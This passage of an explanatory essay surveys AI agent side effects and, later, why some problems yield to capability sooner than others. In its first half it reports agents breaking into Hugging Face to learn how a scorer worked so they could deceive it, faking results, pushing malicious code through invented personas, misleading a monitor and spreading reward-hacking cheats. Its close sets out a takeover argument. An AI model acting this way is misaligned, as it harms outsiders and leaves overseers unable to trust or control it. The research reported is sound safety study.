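|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two small models, Llama and Qwen, attempted harmful actions about as often as GPT-5 but completed them less than half as often, and only because they were less competent. Instructions to consider the context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced these rates of harm but left them substantial.

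These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. An AI model judged the results, though it agreed with people on 94 per cent of the labels that people checked. All nine models tested are now out of date.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents caused a serious side effect in a real company's systems. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a test program. An agent that succeeds gets a secret piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because exploiting the flaw could not lead to the flag.

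OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had shared an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No person had directed them to join, unlike in the attacks by criminals and hostile states.

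Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would examine their work and reject a flag obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face's systems hoping to find data that would show how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. According to METR, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting their flags.

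Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained faked results, though all the fakes that METR saw were small tests.

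OpenAI had already faced a version of the problem on 4 July, when heavy use by agents caused an outage in an internal system. The agents had also been using the system to leave each other messages. OpenAI investigated, replaced the system with a fresh copy and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next day, new agents were communicating through the copy.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI also set the period they could study, which excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The main model involved was an unreleased one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

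### The AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July, Britain's AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had set seven models a challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
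|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because people were vigilant.

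The agent was trying to complete the challenge and had no instructions either to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But agents also acted this way in runs where they could have solved the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

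In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported that when AISI recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked behaviour in other companies' models.

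These results suggest that better knowledge of consequences is not enough to prevent side effects. The robot in the vase example has no information about what the vase is worth. Mythos 5 could describe the harm when asked, but this knowledge often didn't change what it did.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents learned from one another, so a test of a single agent might have missed much of the danger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

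Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When they could see only honest work, 4 per cent did.

A low cheating rate for single agents can be misleading. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is about 69 per cent. Once the system accepts and displays that cheat, most of the other agents may cheat too.

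Catching a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. The timing of a warning mattered more than catching the cheat. One cheater's unlabelled work led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat.

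Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12 per cent.

The cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent). But most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem.

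Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a model can resist cheating, though this may depend on the setting. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

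### Do more capable models cause fewer side effects?

A more capable robot is more likely to notice a vase in its path and go around it. But it can also open doors that a simpler robot couldn't and break things in other rooms, so the net effect has to be measured.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether models attempted forbidden shortcuts in tests of cyber skills. Every model it tested sometimes did, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on the details of a model's training, as well as on its capability.

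Some newer models behave better. Anthropic investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer Claude models also attacked less in AISI's replays. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that those models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.

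However, newer models also seem better at recognising tests. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The newer Claude models in AISI's replays more often said they were being tested, and OpenAI's system card reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

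A model that recognises a test could distort the results in either direction. It might behave well because it is being observed, and so do more harm in real use than the test suggests. Or it might attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, and so do less harm in real use. The second possibility is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 also kept stating that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In Anthropic's later checks, the same false statements misled an AI monitor, which missed the incident.

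There is some evidence that training helped. Anthropic found that newer models did better on a separate test of biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. More alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, also reduced this tendency. The improvement is therefore probably real, but nobody knows how much carries over to ordinary work.

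### The rate of incidents and the total

AI agents can cause more side effects in total even as the rate per task falls sharply. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year and one task in 1,000 has a side effect, for a total of 1,000. If later agents cause side effects a tenth as often but carry out a hundred times as many tasks, the yearly total rises to 10,000. The total falls only if the rate falls by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows.

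Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. If companies kept spending the same amount on the same kind of work, they could run four times as many tasks each year as the year before. The number of incidents per task would then have to fall by three-quarters a year to keep the total number of incidents steady. The number of tasks may grow more slowly if companies switch to larger, more expensive models, or faster if they increase their budgets.

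Nobody has a reliable incident rate for ordinary tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, or one per 120 million. But many of those transcripts came from agents without internet access, which could not have attacked an outsider. In AISI's test, where Mythos 5 had open access and a hard challenge, it acted outside its limits in about one run in five. The two rates are so far apart mostly because they cover different situations.

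More incidents don't necessarily leave people worse off, because the extra tasks also do good. If each task is worth £10 and each incident costs £2,000, the net gain in the example rises from £8 million to £980 million a year. But AISI warns that more capable models may find forbidden shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect. If the average incident cost £200,000, incidents would do £2 billion of harm a year and the tasks would bring £1 billion of benefit. A few very large incidents could raise the average that much.

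AI agents may also harm people other than those they benefit. OpenAI ran its July experiments to learn about its own models, but Hugging Face, which had no part in them, had to shut the agents out.

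## Why some problems yield to capability sooner than others

Growing capability has sometimes solved long-standing problems almost completely. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. Other successes include the repair of the ozone layer, the prediction of protein structures and the mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026. Comparing these successes with slower cases helps to explain why some problems last much longer than others.

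### Smallpox, ozone and proteins

Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet the disease was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. The World Health Organization (WHO) then began a more intensive campaign, with freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that was easy to use. Its teams increasingly looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

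Smallpox was easy to check for because almost everyone who caught it got a visible rash. Searchers could show villagers a photograph of a patient and ask whether they had seen anyone like that. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after two years of searching found no more natural cases.

Eradicating smallpox had side effects, but so far they have done far less harm than the disease did. The vaccine killed about one in a million people who received it for the first time. Now that routine vaccination has stopped, fewer people are immune to the related virus mpox, but its outbreaks since 2022 have killed fewer people than smallpox killed in an average week of 1967. The worst remaining danger is that someone will release the smallpox virus deliberately. Two laboratories still hold samples of it, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built the related horsepox virus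 from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

CFCs replaced poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators, but they also damaged the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this damage in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty controls. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state until around 2066.

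Anyone with the right instruments can check compliance with the ban on CFCs by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do trap heat. The switch still reduced global warming because CFCs trap more heat than HFCs. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too.

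AlphaFold has predicted 200 million protein structures, too many to check one by one. Its developers tested its accuracy in a competition that uses proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 it scored a median of 92 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as laboratory work. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and for human proteins only 58 per cent of the parts scored high enough to count as confident. It has therefore solved less of the problem than the total suggests, but biologists can see which parts of a prediction to treat with caution.

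Knowing more protein structures has caused little trouble so far. Related AI tools that design new proteins are riskier. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that such tools could redesign known toxins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. They had worked with the suppliers on a patch before publishing.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) describes the proof as around 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs.

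Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, but the community that develops Lean confirmed this proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. 科学网's *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the checks. The code used the standard statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had reviewed many times. Dozens of researchers compiled the code independently and got identical proof files. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement and not an easier, similar one. Several independently written checkers then accepted every step of the proof. The community declared "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

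A checker of this kind follows each step mechanically, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) adds that researchers can reuse every smaller result in the library for good, so Lean becomes easier to use as more people contribute.

The speed of the Riemann proof surprised even experts. As late as October, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond AI and that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems, so far, to rely only on existing kinds of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching far more moves than a person could. Such a search needs a quick way to discard the bad routes among the many it tries.

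The main new problem is that nobody has read the whole proof. The version in ordinary mathematical writing is over 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. A readable proof about the flow of an idealised fluid came first and the Riemann result last.

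More results may arrive as proofs that people don't understand. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, observed in September that researchers were using Lean to confirm that they had proved a theorem before they wrote an explanation. The backlog of such proofs could therefore grow while the backlog of open problems shrinks. That matters to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true, but it does little harm to anyone else. The proof doesn't give code-breakers a new tool, because they could already assume the hypothesis was true and try any method that relied on it.

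### What the successes have in common

In all these cases the goal was clear, and checking a solution was easier than finding one. No opponent adapted to the solutions, and they mostly stayed in place. The ozone layer fits this pattern least well, since manufacturers at first resisted controls and some later broke the ban. But a factory that makes illegal CFCs can't easily hide its emissions from instruments that sample the air.

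A list of successes can't show that these features caused them, just as The Consilience Project's list of failures couldn't show how often solutions go wrong. Two other campaigns against disease are a better test, because they had equally clear goals but lacked some of the other features.

Polio has taken longer to eradicate than smallpox, which disappeared within eleven years of the start of its intensive campaign. The polio campaign began in 1988, when the disease paralysed about 350,000 people a year, and had cut wild cases to 99 in 2024. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread unnoticed for months. Militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally mutates and starts outbreaks of its own.

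Malaria was harder still. The campaign WHO launched in 1955 relied heavily on DDT, and mosquitoes evolved resistance to it. Funding also fell, and in 1969 WHO gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in the near future. The comparison suggests that a missing feature can slow a solution without preventing it, and that a target that adapts can undo some of the progress.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

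Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a similar test in a 2008 article in *Nature*. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their three rules for judging whether a technology can fix a social problem. The technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect. People must be able to assess its results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. And research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technology that already exists.

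A vaccine easily meets the criteria in Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*. It contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system, and people can count the cases it prevents. Teaching children to read does not meet the criteria, because the result depends on the teacher, the child and the home, and no method has won lasting agreement. Hill notes that both subjects have been studied extensively, so lack of research doesn't explain the difference.

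Sarewitz and Nelson may have been too pessimistic about reading. Mississippi's fourth-graders rose from 49th among US states in reading in 2013 to 9th in 2024, after the state adopted phonics-based lessons, which teach children to connect letters with sounds. The state also retrained teachers, sent coaches into schools and made some weak readers repeat a year, and researchers still dispute how much each change contributed. This fits the general point that knowledge spreads more slowly when people have to practise it than when it is built into a product.

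The rule about existing technology helps explain AI's recent successes. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had collected over fifty years, and the Riemann proof drew on Mathlib. An AI without such earlier work to build on would probably have progressed much more slowly.

Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* applies the rules to the pandemic and contrasts spectacles, which nobody objects to, with nuclear power, which remains controversial. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing between them. Using the rules as only part of the process seems right, because they don't account for adversaries. A software patch more or less passes all three rules, yet attackers can respond by looking for another flaw.

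### When the slowest part stays slow

Even a problem with a clear goal and a test that is easy to run can take years if one necessary stage doesn't speed up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a council needs 280 days to replace a collapsed retaining wall, with 252 days for surveys, design and paperwork and 28 for the concrete to harden. If AI did the first 90 per cent of the job instantly, the job would still take 28 days, which is only ten times faster. If AI instead did that part ten times faster, the job would take about 53 days, which is 5.3 times faster.

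The law limits how soon any one wall is ready, but need not limit how many the town can build. Concrete can harden in a hundred walls at once, so the solving rate could rise a hundredfold while each wall still took 28 days. But if each wall needed 28 days of work from the town's only building inspector, the town could finish just 13 a year. A stage that only requires waiting therefore slows the clearing of a backlog much less than one that ties up a scarce person or machine.

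Economists call a related effect Baumol's cost disease. In 1966 William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they will leave for industries where machines have made workers more productive. As other things become cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the work that hasn't sped up.

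Tadepalli's model of AI research includes this effect. Even if AI has unlimited computing power, when it can do only a share α of research tasks, research output can't exceed (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human researchers would produce alone. σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. When σ is zero, extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all, and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law.

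| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.25 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 460 times | 134,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 for how well one task can replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software, although they measured how well AI replaces human effort. At 90 per cent automation, switching between these two figures changes the limit on how much faster a field can move by a factor of 17. The share of tasks that AI can do, which companies often report, is therefore a poor guide to how much a whole field will speed up.

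### Trials, building sites and permits

In drug development, extra work on one stage can seldom replace another stage. The industry group BIO estimated that between 2011 and 2020 a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years from its first human trial to approval, including 1.3 years of regulatory review. If finding the drug took five years before that, an AI that found it instantly would shorten the total time by only about a third.

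AI can still help by choosing better drugs to test. BIO found that about 8 per cent of drugs that enter human trials win approval. Doubling that share would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials, even if no trial became shorter.

Trials can also speed up when the need is great. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, and American regulators authorised it about eleven months later. The company overlapped stages that usually run in sequence, and the government paid for production before the results were in. The virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccine worked. Stages can also overlap in trials of a drug that slows dementia, but the results would still take much longer because the disease takes years to progress.

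Construction has been slow to gain from new technology. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated that output per worker in American construction was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. A large project may also need official approval before construction starts, and between 2010 and 2018 US federal agencies took an average of 4.5 years to complete an environmental impact statement.

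AI can draft such a statement quickly, but it can also draft objections. In 2025 a British service called Objector began charging £45 for AI-prepared objections to planning applications. If objections become cheaper and officials must read each one, approval could take longer, much as easier reporting of flaws can overload software maintainers.

These delays are partly a matter of choice, unlike the time concrete takes to harden, and a government could shorten them by changing the law. But some of them prevent harm. American regulators kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere.

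Approval also matters less when people can use a solution without it. According to 科学网, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it considers a prize for the Riemann proof. Mathematicians can build on the theorem in the meantime, but patients usually can't take a drug before regulators approve it.

### Problems without an agreed solution

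Sometimes people can't agree on what would count as a solution. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, where everyone can tell when the work is finished.

Suppose the town's high street is losing shops. Drivers blame a lack of parking, cyclists blame traffic and shopkeepers blame high rents, and each explanation points to a different remedy. If the council closes the street to cars, no test will show conclusively that the closure solved the problem. The council can't simply reverse the experiment either, because a shop that closes may never reopen.

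Rittel and Webber drew the line between tame and wicked problems too sharply. Later writers, including John Alford and Brian Head (2017), treat wickedness as a matter of degree. For example, an AI could estimate how many customers arrive by car, which might settle part of an argument about traffic on a high street. But it couldn't settle whether quiet streets matter more than a short walk from the car park, unless people changed their minds about what they want.

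People can also agree on the facts and still have conflicting interests. If a bypass is worth £3 million to drivers and costs shopkeepers £1 million in lost trade, the drivers could pay the shopkeepers any amount in between and both groups would be better off. But shopkeepers have a reason to exaggerate their losses and drivers to understate their gains, so they may never agree. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's valuation and a deal might or might not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile deal.

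Better evidence might remove that limit, though more intelligence doesn't. If each group let an AI check its accounts without showing them to the other, both would have less room to exaggerate. The Montreal Protocol also had to overcome conflicting interests. It set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change and restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

### Will philosophy keep up?

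Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, worries about questions that people have no agreed method for answering. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. People could answer them before building advanced AI, work out how philosophical reasoning operates and program that into the AI, or have the AI learn it from people. They could also pause technological progress and think for a very long time, or build AI that helps its users while they work on the answers. Dai thinks competition and human weaknesses make each of these approaches likely to go wrong.

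*Wei Dai's Shortform* gives more specific examples. Deciding how to treat AI systems may require understanding consciousness. Protecting people from manipulation by AI may require a reliable way to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which Dai thinks could take decades to develop. He doubts that people can solve all such problems in time without a long pause in AI development. AI safety research may face a similar lag.

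Lean can reject a false step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no comparable tool exists for arguments about ethics. Even when a question is well defined, its answer can be slow to check. Confirming that a chess move is the best one may take as long as finding it, because the checker has to consider every reply. Philosophical arguments also attract objections, replies and further objections, often with no clear winner. In an interview about handing decisions to AI, Forethought asks whether people could tell that an AI was better than any human at philosophy.

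Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai in 2019 that philosophy already lags behind technology, so the relevant question is whether AI will widen the gap. He thought AI might narrow it, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and animals can't do it at all, so philosophy may have more room for improvement than technology. Shah called this intuition fragile. He also suggested that an AI that followed its users' wishes could help them with philosophy, provided enough of them cared about getting it right.

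Dai answered that companies have more reason to pay for technical skill than for philosophical skill. He also thought the obvious way to teach an AI philosophy, training it on human examples, was riskier than leaving the work to people. The question was still open seven years later, when Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a conversation with Dai, asked whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. The successes of 2026 are evidence that technical skill can advance very quickly, but they don't measure philosophical progress, so they can't show how fast the gap is changing.

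### AI as a mediator, forecaster and negotiator

When disagreement is the main obstacle to solving a problem, AI might help people reach a decision even if it can't supply the answer. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with thousands of people in Britain. It read a small group's views on a political question, drafted a statement meant to win broad support and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But participants were discussing policies they had no power to enact, so the result didn't affect their homes or jobs.

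Forecasting is easier to test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Its score was based on the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026. A council that trusted such forecasts could use them to settle how much traffic a bypass would attract, but it would still have to decide whose homes the road should pass.

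AI agents can also bargain. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from entrants in a competition. Agents with warm instructions reached more agreements, while dominant ones tended to win a larger share. If each shopkeeper and driver had such an agent, the agents might find a deal that a public meeting would miss. But people might have reason to choose the more dominant agent, and the deal could favour whoever could afford the better one.

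The same conversational skill can make deliberation worse. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Some training and prompting methods made the models considerably more persuasive but also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. A mediator and a propagandist could therefore use much the same model, and participants might not know which of them had written its instructions.

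## Limits on foreseeing and controlling one's own effects

The strong form of the claim requires a system to solve every problem that its use causes. To do that, the system would have to notice each of its harmful effects and find a response that works. Results from control theory, physics and computer science show limits on how far any system can do this. These limits would remain even if drug trials were instant and everyone agreed on what to do.

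### Six storms and three responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the best-known of these limits, the law of requisite variety, in his 1956 textbook on cybernetics, the study of control. Suppose a keeper looks after a reservoir above the town, and a storm raises the water by between 1 and 6 centimetres. The keeper can open zero, one or two gates, and each open gate lowers the water by 2 centimetres. The table shows the final water level in centimetres relative to normal.

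| Storm adds | No gates | One gate | Two gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 cm | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 cm | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 cm | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 cm | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| 6 cm | +6 | +4 | +2 |

If the keeper opens no gates for the two smallest storms, one for the next two and two for the largest two, the water always ends at +1 or +2. No plan can hold it to a single level. For any given number of open gates, each storm leads to a different level, so three responses can produce the same level for at most three of the six storms. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which here is 6/3 = 2.

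Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. The formula subtracts instead of dividing because it measures variety as a logarithm. K is passive buffering, such as a marsh that soaks up some of the rain. If the marsh left only three possible rises, of 2, 4 and 6 centimetres, the keeper could end at +2 every time.

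Having enough responses doesn't help a keeper who can't tell which one to use. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* treats knowing which to use as a separate condition. If he chose gates without measuring the storm, the water could end up anywhere from −3 to +6.

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) objected that Ashby's principle is "a limited tautology" and not a general law. The principle does follow from simple counting, and it applies only where the same response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. It doesn't apply to a roof, for example, because a roof is a single response that keeps out storms of different sizes.

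The law also covers the number of outcomes but not how harmful they are. If houses flood only when the water is more than 3 centimetres above normal, and low water harms nobody, the keeper can open both gates for every storm without measuring anything. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's book also covers systems that people must regulate even though they are too large for anyone to know completely.

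A more capable AI can respond in more ways, but it also acts on more of the world and so causes more kinds of disturbance. Ashby's law doesn't determine which grows faster.

### Forecasts and the people who read them

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The simulated weather soon looked nothing like the first run. In such chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3 degrees, it lasts 2 × log₂(30), or about 10 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only about 20 days. In real weather the gain would probably be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

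Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose 2,000 drivers choose between an old road that always takes 20 minutes and a bypass that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If an app forecasts 10 minutes for the bypass, everyone uses it and the trip takes 30. If the app forecasts 30 minutes, nobody uses the bypass, though the trip would have taken 10. A forecast of 20 minutes comes true if half the drivers take each road. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

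No forecast of a program's behavior can be right if the program reads the forecast and does the opposite. Alan Turing used a similar program in 1936 to prove that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what a program eventually computes.

Rival AIs make prediction harder still. Two systems with equal computing power can't each run a full simulation of the other, because each simulation would have to include the other's simulation of it. They can use simpler models, as chess players do, but those will sometimes be wrong.

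### The argument of Landry and Ellen

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen argue that because of such limits, an AI that maintains itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if it started with good intentions. Ellen explains the reasoning in *The Control Problem* (2023), and Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets it out in nine steps, summarised here:

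1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects lead parts of the AI to favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have.
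6. Parts that best meet their own needs gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore expands and destroys all biological life as a side effect.

In this argument, Ellen defines AI as machinery that learns and makes its own replacement parts without people, so it would include mines, chip factories and robots as well as programs.

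The first two steps are well supported. Ellen describes control as a loop in which the AI detects an effect, models it, simulates its consequences, compares them with its goals and corrects it. Losses compound across the loop, so if each of the five stages handles 90 per cent of the effects that reach it, only 59 per cent are corrected. If the misses are random, running the loop five times would leave only about 1 per cent uncorrected, but repetition doesn't help with an effect that the sensors can't detect.

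Step 7 is weaker than it looks. The conditions machines need conflict with those people need only if the machines change the world outside their factories. Ellen points out that making chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C, which would kill a person, but today that heat stays inside furnaces, and people live near the factories. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, a critic suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen replied that machines that stayed on Earth would still multiply there. Landry estimates that the process would destroy ecosystems in less than 500 years, but Ellen's essay includes no calculation for this figure.

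The argument depends mostly on step 5. Petillo writes that proving it is beyond the scope of his essay, which argues only that the conclusion is plausible, and Ellen's essay leaves out the formal reasoning. The critic therefore called the argument a plausible scenario, not a logical necessity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that nobody has rigorously shown that people can control highly capable AI either, so the lack of a proof for either position is little evidence for the other.

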